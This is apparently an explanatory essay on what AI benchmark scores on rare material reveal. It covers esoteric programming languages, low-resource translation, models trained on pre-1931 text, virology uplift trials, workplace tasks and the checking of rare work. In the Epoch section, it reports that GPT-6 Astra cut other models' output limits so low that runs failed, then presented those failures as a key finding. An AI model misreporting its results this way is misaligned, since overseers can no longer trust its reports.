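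GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the stronger models released since. The problems and their tests are also public, so later models may have trained on them. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 unpublished problems in November 2026 and possibly a new language, such as Malbolge.

### Useful, private and newly invented languages

Many companies use internal languages and file formats that never appear online. FORM, a language for symbolic algebra, is a public example of a useful language with little code online. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM without giving them documentation. On two sets of problems, no model wrote a valid program, whether it had 8 billion parameters or 756 billion. On a third set, GLM-5.3 solved 46.9% of the problems, GLM-5.2 solved 40.6%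 and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 37.5%.

The paper concludes that FORM is practically absent from the models' training data. The results on the third set make this doubtful, because a model can't guess the syntax of a language it has never seen. The models had probably read enough FORM code to solve general problems, but not those that depend on the language's special idioms. The paper similarly explains the difference between the sets by saying that the third set's problems are self-contained and resemble ordinary symbolic programming.

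Users of such a language can usually give an agent the manual, but it may be too long to read in full for every task. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that looks up what it needs. The system splits the documentation by chapter, and the agent can view the table of contents, open a section or search by meaning. Searching by meaning helps because a model that doesn't know the language may not know the manual's terms either. The agent then runs code to check what it has read, and revises its program until the program passes or the agent runs out of turns.

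Researchers who invent a new language can be sure that a model has seen no code in it. *CFLBENCH*, by Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues, introduces 19 small languages with similar commands but different rules for which command runs next. Each language has two tasks that a model can solve by generalizing from examples, and two that also require it to experiment by running short programs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

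| Model | Examples suffice | Experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.7 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.2 | 31.6 |

All 19 languages are equally absent from the training data, so rarity can't explain the difference between the two kinds of task. Despite this absence, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 still solved 36 of the 38 tasks with sufficient examples. Rustagi and colleagues conclude that learning a language's rules through experiments is a separate weakness. The tasks that call for experiments may also be harder in other ways. The commands resemble assembly language, a common way of writing instructions for a processor, so the models had some related knowledge to draw on.

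CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) gives models less information. Its language is private and uses only 22 characters, ten of them digits. A model sees the list of valid symbols, one example program and its output, but no documentation. In one task, the example prints powers of two, and the model has to write a program that prints the Fibonacci sequence. The model has 50 attempts, and can use each one to run an experiment or submit a solution. *EsoBench* has six types of task, with five versions of each.

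A solution on attempt k earns 102 − 2k points, from 100 on the first attempt down to 2 on the last. The final score is the average over all 30 tasks, so it depends on both how many tasks a model solves and how many attempts it needs. A model that solves every task on attempt 26 scores 50, the same as one that solves half the tasks on the first attempt and fails the rest.

Nine of the first 16 models tested on EsoBench solved exactly five of the 30 tasks. The easiest task has five versions, and CaseysEvals says it requires no knowledge of the language, so these models may have learned almost nothing usable from their experiments. They date from 2025 or earlier, before the agents that solved nearly all of EsoLang-Bench. Those agents also had instructions that listed each language's commands and warned of common mistakes, which EsoBench does not provide.

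## Human languages with little text and models trained on old text

A model translating into a human language with little written text can't check its output the way an agent can run a Brainfuck program, so it depends on its training and the prompt. Researchers use such languages to test how much a model can learn from a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. The test measures this only if the model was not already trained on text about the language, which is hard to guarantee. Another approach is to train a model only on text from before 1931, then test it on something invented later.

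### One grammar book for Kalamang

Kalamang is a Papuan language that is almost absent from the web. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it for a translation test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). The model receives a word list, a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. It then translates 50 short sentences into Kalamang and 50 into English.

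The benchmark scores translations with chrF, which compares them with a reference translation by looking at sequences of one to six characters. If P is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that the translation contains, then

chrF = 100 · 5PR/(4P + R).

A translation with 60% precision and 40% recall gets a chrF score of 43, while one with 40% precision and 60% recall gets 55, so omissions lower the score more than additions do. A correct word with the wrong ending gets partial credit, but a good synonym gets very little. A variant, chrF++, also counts matching words and word pairs.

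*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the original study, a model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, and a linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. That model could not process the whole book at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could, and it scored 59.1 in 2024.

This does not establish that models learn a language from a book better than people do. Aycock, Stap and colleagues object in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that the human learner may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself, and that 50 short, easy sentences may be too few for general conclusions. In *Hire a Linguist!* (2024), one of the researchers, who knew no Manchu, an endangered language of China, translated 35 Manchu sentences in two hours and scored 20.3 on BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference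 translation. A model with a grammar and dictionary scored lower, at 9.1.

### Explanations and example sentences

A grammar book explains rules and illustrates them with translated sentences. To find out whether the explanations or the examples help a model, Aycock and colleagues split the Kalamang book into two parts. Example sentences and word pairs made up 18% of the text, and explanations made up the rest. The table gives chrF++ scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash with different material in the prompt.

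| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences in a cleaner layout | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar sentences for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The example sentences alone did as well as the whole book when the model translated into English. In the other direction, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but formatting the example sentences more cleanly reduced the gap to 0.7. A short prompt with a few well-chosen sentences did better still.

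Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to vocabulary. Scores were higher when the prompt contained more of the words in the test sentences, and this accounted for the results without assuming any extra benefit from explanations. The explanations also contain Kalamang words, which may be why they helped on their own.

The researchers found no evidence that models effectively use grammatical explanations in translation. However, the example sentences include some grammar through glosses, which label each part of a sentence. In "bal se sor=at na", for instance, the glosses label "bal" as dog, "sor" as fish, "na" as consume, and "at" as an ending that marks the object. When the glosses were removed from the examples, translation into Kalamang scored 26.6 instead of 33.7, although removing them made no real difference in the other direction. Glosses also give the meanings of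 words, so not all of the 7-point difference comes from grammar. But models may well use grammatical information when it appears right next to the words it describes.

Aycock and colleagues repeated the test with Nepali and Guarani, two languages that models have probably seen in training. For Nepali, the book changed Gemini's scores by less than a point. For translation into Guarani, the whole book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2, while the examples alone lowered it only to 25.8. A long prompt can therefore lower translation scores when the model already knows some of the language.

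### Newer models and harder sentences

GPT-4.1, released in 2025, also got most of its benefit from translated sentences. Shaw and colleagues measured a chrF score of 17 on Kalamang with no material, 45 with the grammar, 57 with translated sentences and 58 with both. The difference between the last two scores is well within the margin of error. In the published results for Meta's *Llama 4*, the Maverick model scored 54.0 when translating into Kalamang with half the book in its prompt and 50.8 with the full book.

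Models can learn to make better use of reference material on a rare language. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to translate rare languages, using prompts that contained dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages. The reward was the chrF score of the model's translation. Its score on translation into Kalamang, which was not in the training, rose from 26 to 35. Without the reference material, the trained model scored only 17. Given a Kalamang sentence about a man who wanted to bathe but felt cold, it wrote fluent English about a man who sees and hears a sound.

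Across five languages absent from the practice set, rewarding the model's own translations raised its average score from 18 to 27, while training it to reproduce correct translations lowered the average to 9. The second method worked better on the practice languages, so it apparently taught the model those languages at the expense of learning to use reference material.

Šnajdr and colleagues also trained versions that each left out one kind of material. Leaving out the dictionary lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by 8 points, leaving out the sentences lowered it by 7, and leaving out the grammar lowered it by only 1.5. But each prompt had just two grammar passages, which a program chose because their letters overlapped with those of the sentence to be translated. A rule about word order need not share any letters with the sentence it applies to, so better-chosen passages might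 help more.

The high scores on Kalamang also depend on the test sentences being easy. Shaw and colleagues ran a harder test in Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa but little text online. They themselves digitized a 373-page grammar from 1981, so models are unlikely to have trained on it. Native speakers translated long English sentences, such as a warning to wear gloves and safety glasses before using a grass cutter.

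GPT-4.1, given a dictionary and example translations, scored 19 on these sentences, the same as a linguist using the grammar and dictionary. The model scored 33 on simple sentences from a Kanuri language course. Speakers also translated the results back into English, and a judge compared them with native speakers' versions. The model and the linguist again did about equally well, but both fell far short of native speakers. The judge found the model's version closer to the original meaning in about 14% of pairs and the linguist's in about 13%, where 50% would mean parity with native speakers. (The paper reports double these figures.)

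### Rare languages made of common words

How much help a model needs with a language depends partly on how closely it resembles other languages in the model's training data. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 21 deliberately constructed languages. Some, such as Interlingua, take their vocabulary from existing languages, so anyone who knows some French or Spanish can easily guess the meaning of "esseres human nasce libere" (human beings are born free). Others, such as Kotava, have invented vocabularies, which makes the same phrase unrecognizable.

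The ten open-weight models averaged 35 on chrF++ when translating into English from languages with borrowed vocabulary, and 15 from those with invented vocabulary. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised Qwen3.5 9B's scores by 5 points for the first group and 10 for the second.

Jeong and colleagues used infini-gram to estimate how much of each language appears in OLMo 2's training text. Among languages with borrowed vocabulary, those with more training text scored higher, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions of translation. They found no such correlation among languages with invented vocabularies, but they tested only five, too few to rule one out. The amount of Interlingua text understates how familiar the language is to a model, because most of its words resemble common words in other languages.

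### How a test language gets into training data

Publishing a benchmark puts more of the language online. Visser's grammar was already free to download, and a Kalamang dictionary with more than 3,000 entries is also online. The benchmark adds the word list and sentences as plain text, which other researchers can copy into their own repositories, and papers may print sample translations. Web crawls can collect any of these copies, which can then end up in the training data of later models. *SIEVE* (2026) therefore uses the benchmark without printing sample items.

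A model that has read this material may translate well without learning much from the prompt. One way to check is to test the model without any material in the prompt, as Shaw and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. A low score makes prior knowledge less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model may have stored Kalamang words that it can recall only when the prompt contains related text. Calderon and colleagues found this pattern with many Wikipedia facts.

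Another check is to disguise the language. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) replaced the letters of Manchu using a fixed code, so that "amban" became "encep". A model can still translate the disguised text using the dictionary and examples in the prompt, but it can't use Manchu words it learned in training. Scores fell for every model, which suggests that all of them were trained on some Manchu. The drop was small for every model except DeepSeek-V3, so most of the models relied mainly on the prompt.

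A few leaked test sentences alone may have little effect on a model's scores. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) planted test translations from Acehnese, Yoruba and Wolof in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The data otherwise contained no text deliberately chosen from these languages. Even 100 copies changed the larger model's final BLEU scores by less than a point. A leaked grammar, dictionary and set of sentences would give a model much more to learn from, and larger models might benefit more from the same leak.

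### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers can also exclude a whole subject from a model's training data by using only text written before the subject existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose this cutoff because works published before then are in the public domain in the United States.

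They also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but the modern one did better on knowledge questions. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 cut that gap roughly in half.

The most direct test of learning something new used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of old-text and modern models. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts per problem, and measured the share of problems it solved at least once.

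The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with more training computation. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or slight changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text with a shift cipher, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

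Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may, since books from before 1931 explain both subtraction and ciphers. But a model gets credit for a problem if any of 100 attempts succeeds. If its probability of success on each attempt is p, its chance of getting credit is 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is 63% when p is 1%. A model that copies the function and occasionally changes a sign could therefore get credit without understanding why the change works.

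Further training improves talkie somewhat more than examples in a prompt do. The developer of *talkie-1930-coder* trained it on 100,000 records of agents working on software problems, and it then solved an average of 20 out of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 4.5%. These tasks are much harder than adding two numbers, but the result measures what the model can learn from many thousands of examples, not what it can infer from a few.

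### Weak points of talkie

Text from after 1930 got into the training data despite a filter for anachronisms. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents, or from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books.

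Much of the text is also full of scanning errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription programs make fewer errors, but they are based on modern language models and sometimes insert modern facts.

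The talkie model is small by current standards, and it isn't especially accurate about its own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. On its knowledge questions, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If talkie fails at a task, the cause may be its limited general ability rather than the lack of modern text. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text.

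### Looking for leaks

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested for leaks more systematically. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, read about 2.6 times. They collected 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia timelines covering 1700 to 2025 and measured how surprising each model found the descriptions. The measure is

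surprise = −log₂ p / number of bytes,

where p is the probability the model gives to the text. For both TypewriterLM and talkie, surprise began to rise around the cutoff date and stayed higher afterward. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it stayed fairly flat. This suggests that the cutoffs work on average, but an average can hide individual leaks.

The researchers therefore also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and say when they happened. Another model graded the answers. The table shows how often each model gave correct information that was not in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

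| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| talkie, before chat training | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, trained on 287,860 instructions | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, trained on about 1,000 instructions | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM, cutoff 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A low score on later events is weak evidence that a model's training text is clean if the model can't recall earlier events either. TimeCapsuleLLM shows no leaks, but it also recalls almost nothing about the events before its cutoff. The chat version of talkie recalled later events at about one-sixtieth the rate of earlier ones, and the two versions of TypewriterLM did so at about one-thirtieth and one-seventieth. TypewriterLM's lower percentages are therefore not good evidence that its training text is cleaner. The differences are also based on fewer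 than ten later events per model, and some of the correct answers may be guesses from the descriptions.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to errors in how the archive dates its volumes. For a journal or other series, the recorded date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s may be dated before 1913. Questions about major events can reveal such mistakes but are less likely to detect subtler leaks, such as later social attitudes.

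### What a cutoff date controls for

Even the developers of a modern model can rarely be sure how much it has read about a rare language. An early cutoff largely avoids this problem for Python, because nobody had written a Python program, a tutorial or a description of a similar language before 1931. Leaks of later text weaken this guarantee, but a volume that mentions the United Nations is unlikely to teach a model to program.

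The modern twin provides a second control. Comparing a model's results in Python and Brainfuck mixes the effects of rarity with the effects of language design. Talkie and its twin have the same architecture, use the same amount of computation and are tested on the same programming problems, so only their training text differs.

Old text differs from modern text in its scanning errors, mix of subjects and style, as well as in its coverage of computers. Style alone can change scores considerably. Luo and colleagues used a test in which models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They took scenes without modern topics and had Claude rewrite them in the style of the 1800s, so that baking cookies might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3 4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The rewriting may have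 changed the difficulty of some questions, but that would not explain why one model's accuracy rose and the other's fell.

Python problems written in modern English may therefore put talkie at a disadvantage unrelated to programming. A model trained on modern web text with everything about programming removed would better isolate the effect of code. However, developers would have to find every page about programming, which is the difficulty that a cutoff date was meant to avoid.

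## What a score on rare material says about capability

Sharma and colleagues concluded from their agents' results in Brainfuck and other rare languages that tests in familiar languages hide large differences in ability. Their conclusion is a version of a common argument for testing models on rare material:

1. A score on common material mixes memory with skill, because a model can answer either by recalling the solution or by working it out.
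2. Rare material leaves a model nothing to recall.
3. A score on rare material therefore measures skill.
4. The model will show the same skill when people use it.

The opening premise is sound. For example, we can't tell from GPT-5.4's perfect score on 80 Python problems how many of the solutions the model had seen before. The later steps hold only for some kinds of material.

### Separating memory from skill

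Let m be the share of questions whose answers a model recalls, and s the share of the remaining questions that it gets right by working them out. Then

accuracy = m + (1 − m)s.

Suppose a model scores 85% on common questions and 60% on rare ones, and s is the same for both. The table shows three ways a model could get these hypothetical scores.

| Type of question | Skill (s) | Common answers recalled | Rare answers recalled |
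|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts | 0% | 85% | 60% |
| Solvable, with some rare answers in memory | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Solvable, with no rare answers in memory | 60% | 62.5% | 0% |

A model can't work out the founding year of a village clinic by reasoning, so a test of such facts belongs in the first row, and its 60% measures storage and recall. The argument wrongly assumes that the test belongs in the last row. A high score on such a test mostly means that the model is large, and a low score isn't evidence that it reasons badly.

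A model may have memorized the answers to questions about rare material, even when it could work them out. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded almost all of WikiProfile's rare facts, and developers may have generated extra training data on a rare subject.

The formula also assumes that a model is equally skilled on common and rare material. But GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences far more often than shuffled ones written in the same cipher, and Brainfuck is harder to write than Python for reasons unrelated to rarity. If s is lower on rare material for such reasons, the drop from 85% to 60% doesn't show how much the model relied on memory.

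Comparing an old task with a new one of the same kind avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with the strategy video game Slay the Spire (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The game came out nearly a decade ago, so models have learned a lot about it, but its sequel came out only in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win about 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original, so the model's higher score doesn't mean it played the sequel better. But if it had depended mainly on advice it had learned about the original, it would probably have done much worse in the sequel. Some of that advice may still have applied, since the two games are similar.

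### From a test score to a particular use

How well a model's test score reflects its skill in use depends partly on its tools. A test without tools may greatly understate what the model can do when it can search the web or run code, for example on Brainfuck problems.

The mix of common and rare questions matters too. If a use draws a share wᵢ of its questions from frequency group i, and the model's accuracy in that group is aᵢ, then

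expected accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … ,

where the shares add up to 1. Take the invented model that scores 85% on common questions and 60% on rare ones. If 10% of a user's questions are rare, its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5%. If 80% are rare, it is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 60% = 65%. The table adds a second invented model, which is worse on common questions and better on rare ones.

| Share of rare questions | Model with 85% and 60% | Model with 80% and 70% |
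|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.5% | 79.0% |
| One third | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 80% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

The second model is better for people who ask about rare subjects more than a third of the time, and the first is better for people who ask about them less often. Neither the score on common questions nor the score on rare ones is enough on its own to choose between the models. An overall test score is enough only if the test has the same mix of common and rare questions as the user.

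Users seldom know what share of their questions are about rare subjects, because they can't see how often a subject appears in the pretraining data. A group of "rare" questions may combine facts that appear ten times with facts that never appear. A user who asks mainly about facts that never appear should expect less than 60%. The sum also counts all mistakes equally, although a wrong medicine dose matters more than a wrong film director.

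### A test of practical virology

The weighted sum predicts how many questions a model will answer correctly, but not how much those answers will help someone do a job. Researchers have compared the two in biology, where people learn much of the practical knowledge in the lab and seldom write it down.

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure such knowledge. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, of which 172 require images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question lists 4 to 10 statements and the answer must identify all the true ones. A blind guess in this format is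 right at most about once in 16 attempts.

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models. The experts scored 22.2%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. o3's result is impressive for material that is probably rare in text, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned about the experiments or recalled similar problems from obscure papers and forums.

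Zhang and colleagues tested whether untrained people could benefit from this ability. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy alternated between using models and using only the internet. They averaged 5.1% on the VCT without models and 27.7% with them, which is higher than the experts' score.

The scoring makes these differences larger than they would be on single statements. If every question had six statements and the answers were independent, scores of 5.1%, 22.2% and 27.7% would correspond to judging about 61%, 78% and 81% of statements correctly. The novices with models would then be only slightly ahead of the experts.

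Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. The best model by itself had the highest score on most of the study's tests with the relevant data. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate the results its users get, and testing it without tools can understate those results.

### Novices in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial to test whether such scores carry over to physical work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chosen partly for their VCT scores, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The staff who assessed the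 results didn't know who had used models.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the outcome.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for completing all core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
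| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference in the actual results was statistically significant, so the models' high VCT scores did not lead to the large benefit that forecasters expected.

A smaller benefit remains likely. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with models, so chance strongly influenced the main result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimate that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

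*LLM Novice Uplift* found a much larger benefit on written and digital tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that models may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. One reason may be that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice has to work out what to ask and then recognize a wrong answer. In one task, the models often gave participants wrong details, and people with access to models requested the right materials no more often than people without access.

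Some of the necessary skill is also physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Participants who used models more did not do better on the easiest core task, the only one with enough successes to check. The participants had only four hours of training, so people who are better at using models might still get more out of them.

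One trial can't establish how well VCT scores predict practical help. That would require comparing models with different scores, but participants in this trial could switch freely among several strong ones. The models also date from mid-2025. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends new trials about every six months to check benchmarks against results with people. It also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate effects outside a study.

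### Real work at Epoch AI

A model can do office work itself, without relying on a person's physical skill. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. The tasks apply common skills to Epoch's own projects and standards, which models have probably read little about. Each model got its own workspace, one attempt per task and roughly the information a new employee would get.

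*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with 65% each. The score is the share of Epoch's requirements for human work that a model's output met, not the share of tasks the model completed. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. Missing knowledge probably didn't cause either mistake. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly knew that a low limit can cut off an answer, but it didn't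 consider this explanation for its own results.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November. Again, none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. So leading on benchmarks doesn't ensure acceptable work on a particular employer's tasks.

The study covers only 11 tasks at one organization, so the results might differ elsewhere. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, which makes the remaining set harder. Because the study did not vary how familiar the material was, it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from rarity.

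In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) found a different weakness in three broader tests of paid work, whose tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show whether a model could do a whole job. One of them, the Remote Labor Index, measures how often human judges rate a model's work on a freelance project as at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than earlier ones did.

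### New mathematics from known methods

Models have done far better in research mathematics, where they can't recall answers to unsolved problems. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Points in a suitably scaled square grid form about n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs, where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true for every arrangement. The model's proof constructs arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Any such δ, however small, refutes the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The number of pairs per point therefore grows at least as fast as n^0.014, which is very slow, since n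 must become about 10^71 times as large for n^0.014 to rise tenfold.

The model could not have recalled this proof, and its training text would have led it toward the wrong answer. Most mathematicians had assumed for 80 years that Erdős was right, according to Smithsonian Magazine. OpenAI had built the model for general use, not specifically for mathematics or this problem.

But the model could recall the methods. The proof uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which come from algebraic number theory, a field that studies extensions of the whole numbers. Specialists knew these tools well but were surprised that the tools had consequences for distances in a plane. The connection between the two well-documented fields was new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom expects AI to solve more open problems this way, by finding unexpected connections and pushing existing methods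 to their limits.

The result is therefore strong evidence that models can reason their way to something new when the methods are well documented. It is much weaker evidence about work whose methods hardly anyone has written down, such as an old craft or a hospital's own procedures. Strength in mathematics doesn't carry over evenly to software, even though software is also well documented. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

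Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing how the model found it. This lets a developer try many problems, discard the failed attempts and publish the proofs that are correct. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the result shows what the model can do at its best, not how often it succeeds. In Epoch's tests, the models had only one attempt at each task, and the novices in the laboratory often couldn't tell whether a model's advice was right until they tried it.

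## Whether rare knowledge is harder to oversee

The people or models that check a model's answers are likely to miss more mistakes on rare material, because they have less knowledge of it. But people can check some rare work without knowing much about the subject, and some work on common subjects is hard even for experts to judge.

### Programs, citations, arguments and essays

An overseer who knows no Brainfuck can check a Brainfuck program by running it and comparing its output with the right answers. This works even for the 24,500-character program that Claude Opus 4.6 produced, which hardly anyone could check by reading. But a program would still pass if it failed only on inputs that EsoLang-Bench's six tests per problem don't cover.

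An obscure citation is also rare but easy to check, because a database can confirm that the work exists. Smith and colleagues used a system that checked 8,913 references by searching OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and registries of document identifiers. It gives each detail 1 point if it matches and −1 if it is contradicted, then weights the title and identifier at 25% each, the authors at 20%, and the year and journal at 15% each. A reference with the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal and identifier scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The procedure is the same for a topic with 32 scholarly works as for one with 1.2 million. Checking whether a paper supports a particular claim takes more work, because someone has to read the paper.

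Arguments in very small research fields are rare and hard to check. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculation problems from specialists in theoretical physics, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. One problem concerns a kind of black hole in four dimensions, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. An overseer from outside the field would see a real paper and correctly copied formulas, and could easily miss the mistake. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation.

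An essay can be hard to grade even when every examiner knows the subject. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it a 1 objected that it left out the decisive section of the law, while another considered that section implicit in the reasoning. Three models scored it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. This is a single answer, so it doesn't show how much examiners usually disagree. The models' closer agreement isn't evidence that they graded it better.

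Rarity therefore matters most when an overseer can't run the work or look it up and has to rely on its own knowledge.

### Judging an answer without knowing it

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how well models grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people then marked every answer, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the three reached no clear verdict.

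Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, a judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human verdicts by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the share of cases in which judge and humans agree, and c is the share expected by chance. If they agree 90% of the time and chance would give 50%, κ is 0.8. The table separates the questions that each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

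| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, all five judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer. Giving them an expert's answer restored most of the agreement, so they mainly lacked the right answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, did better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one, although the two models failed on different questions.

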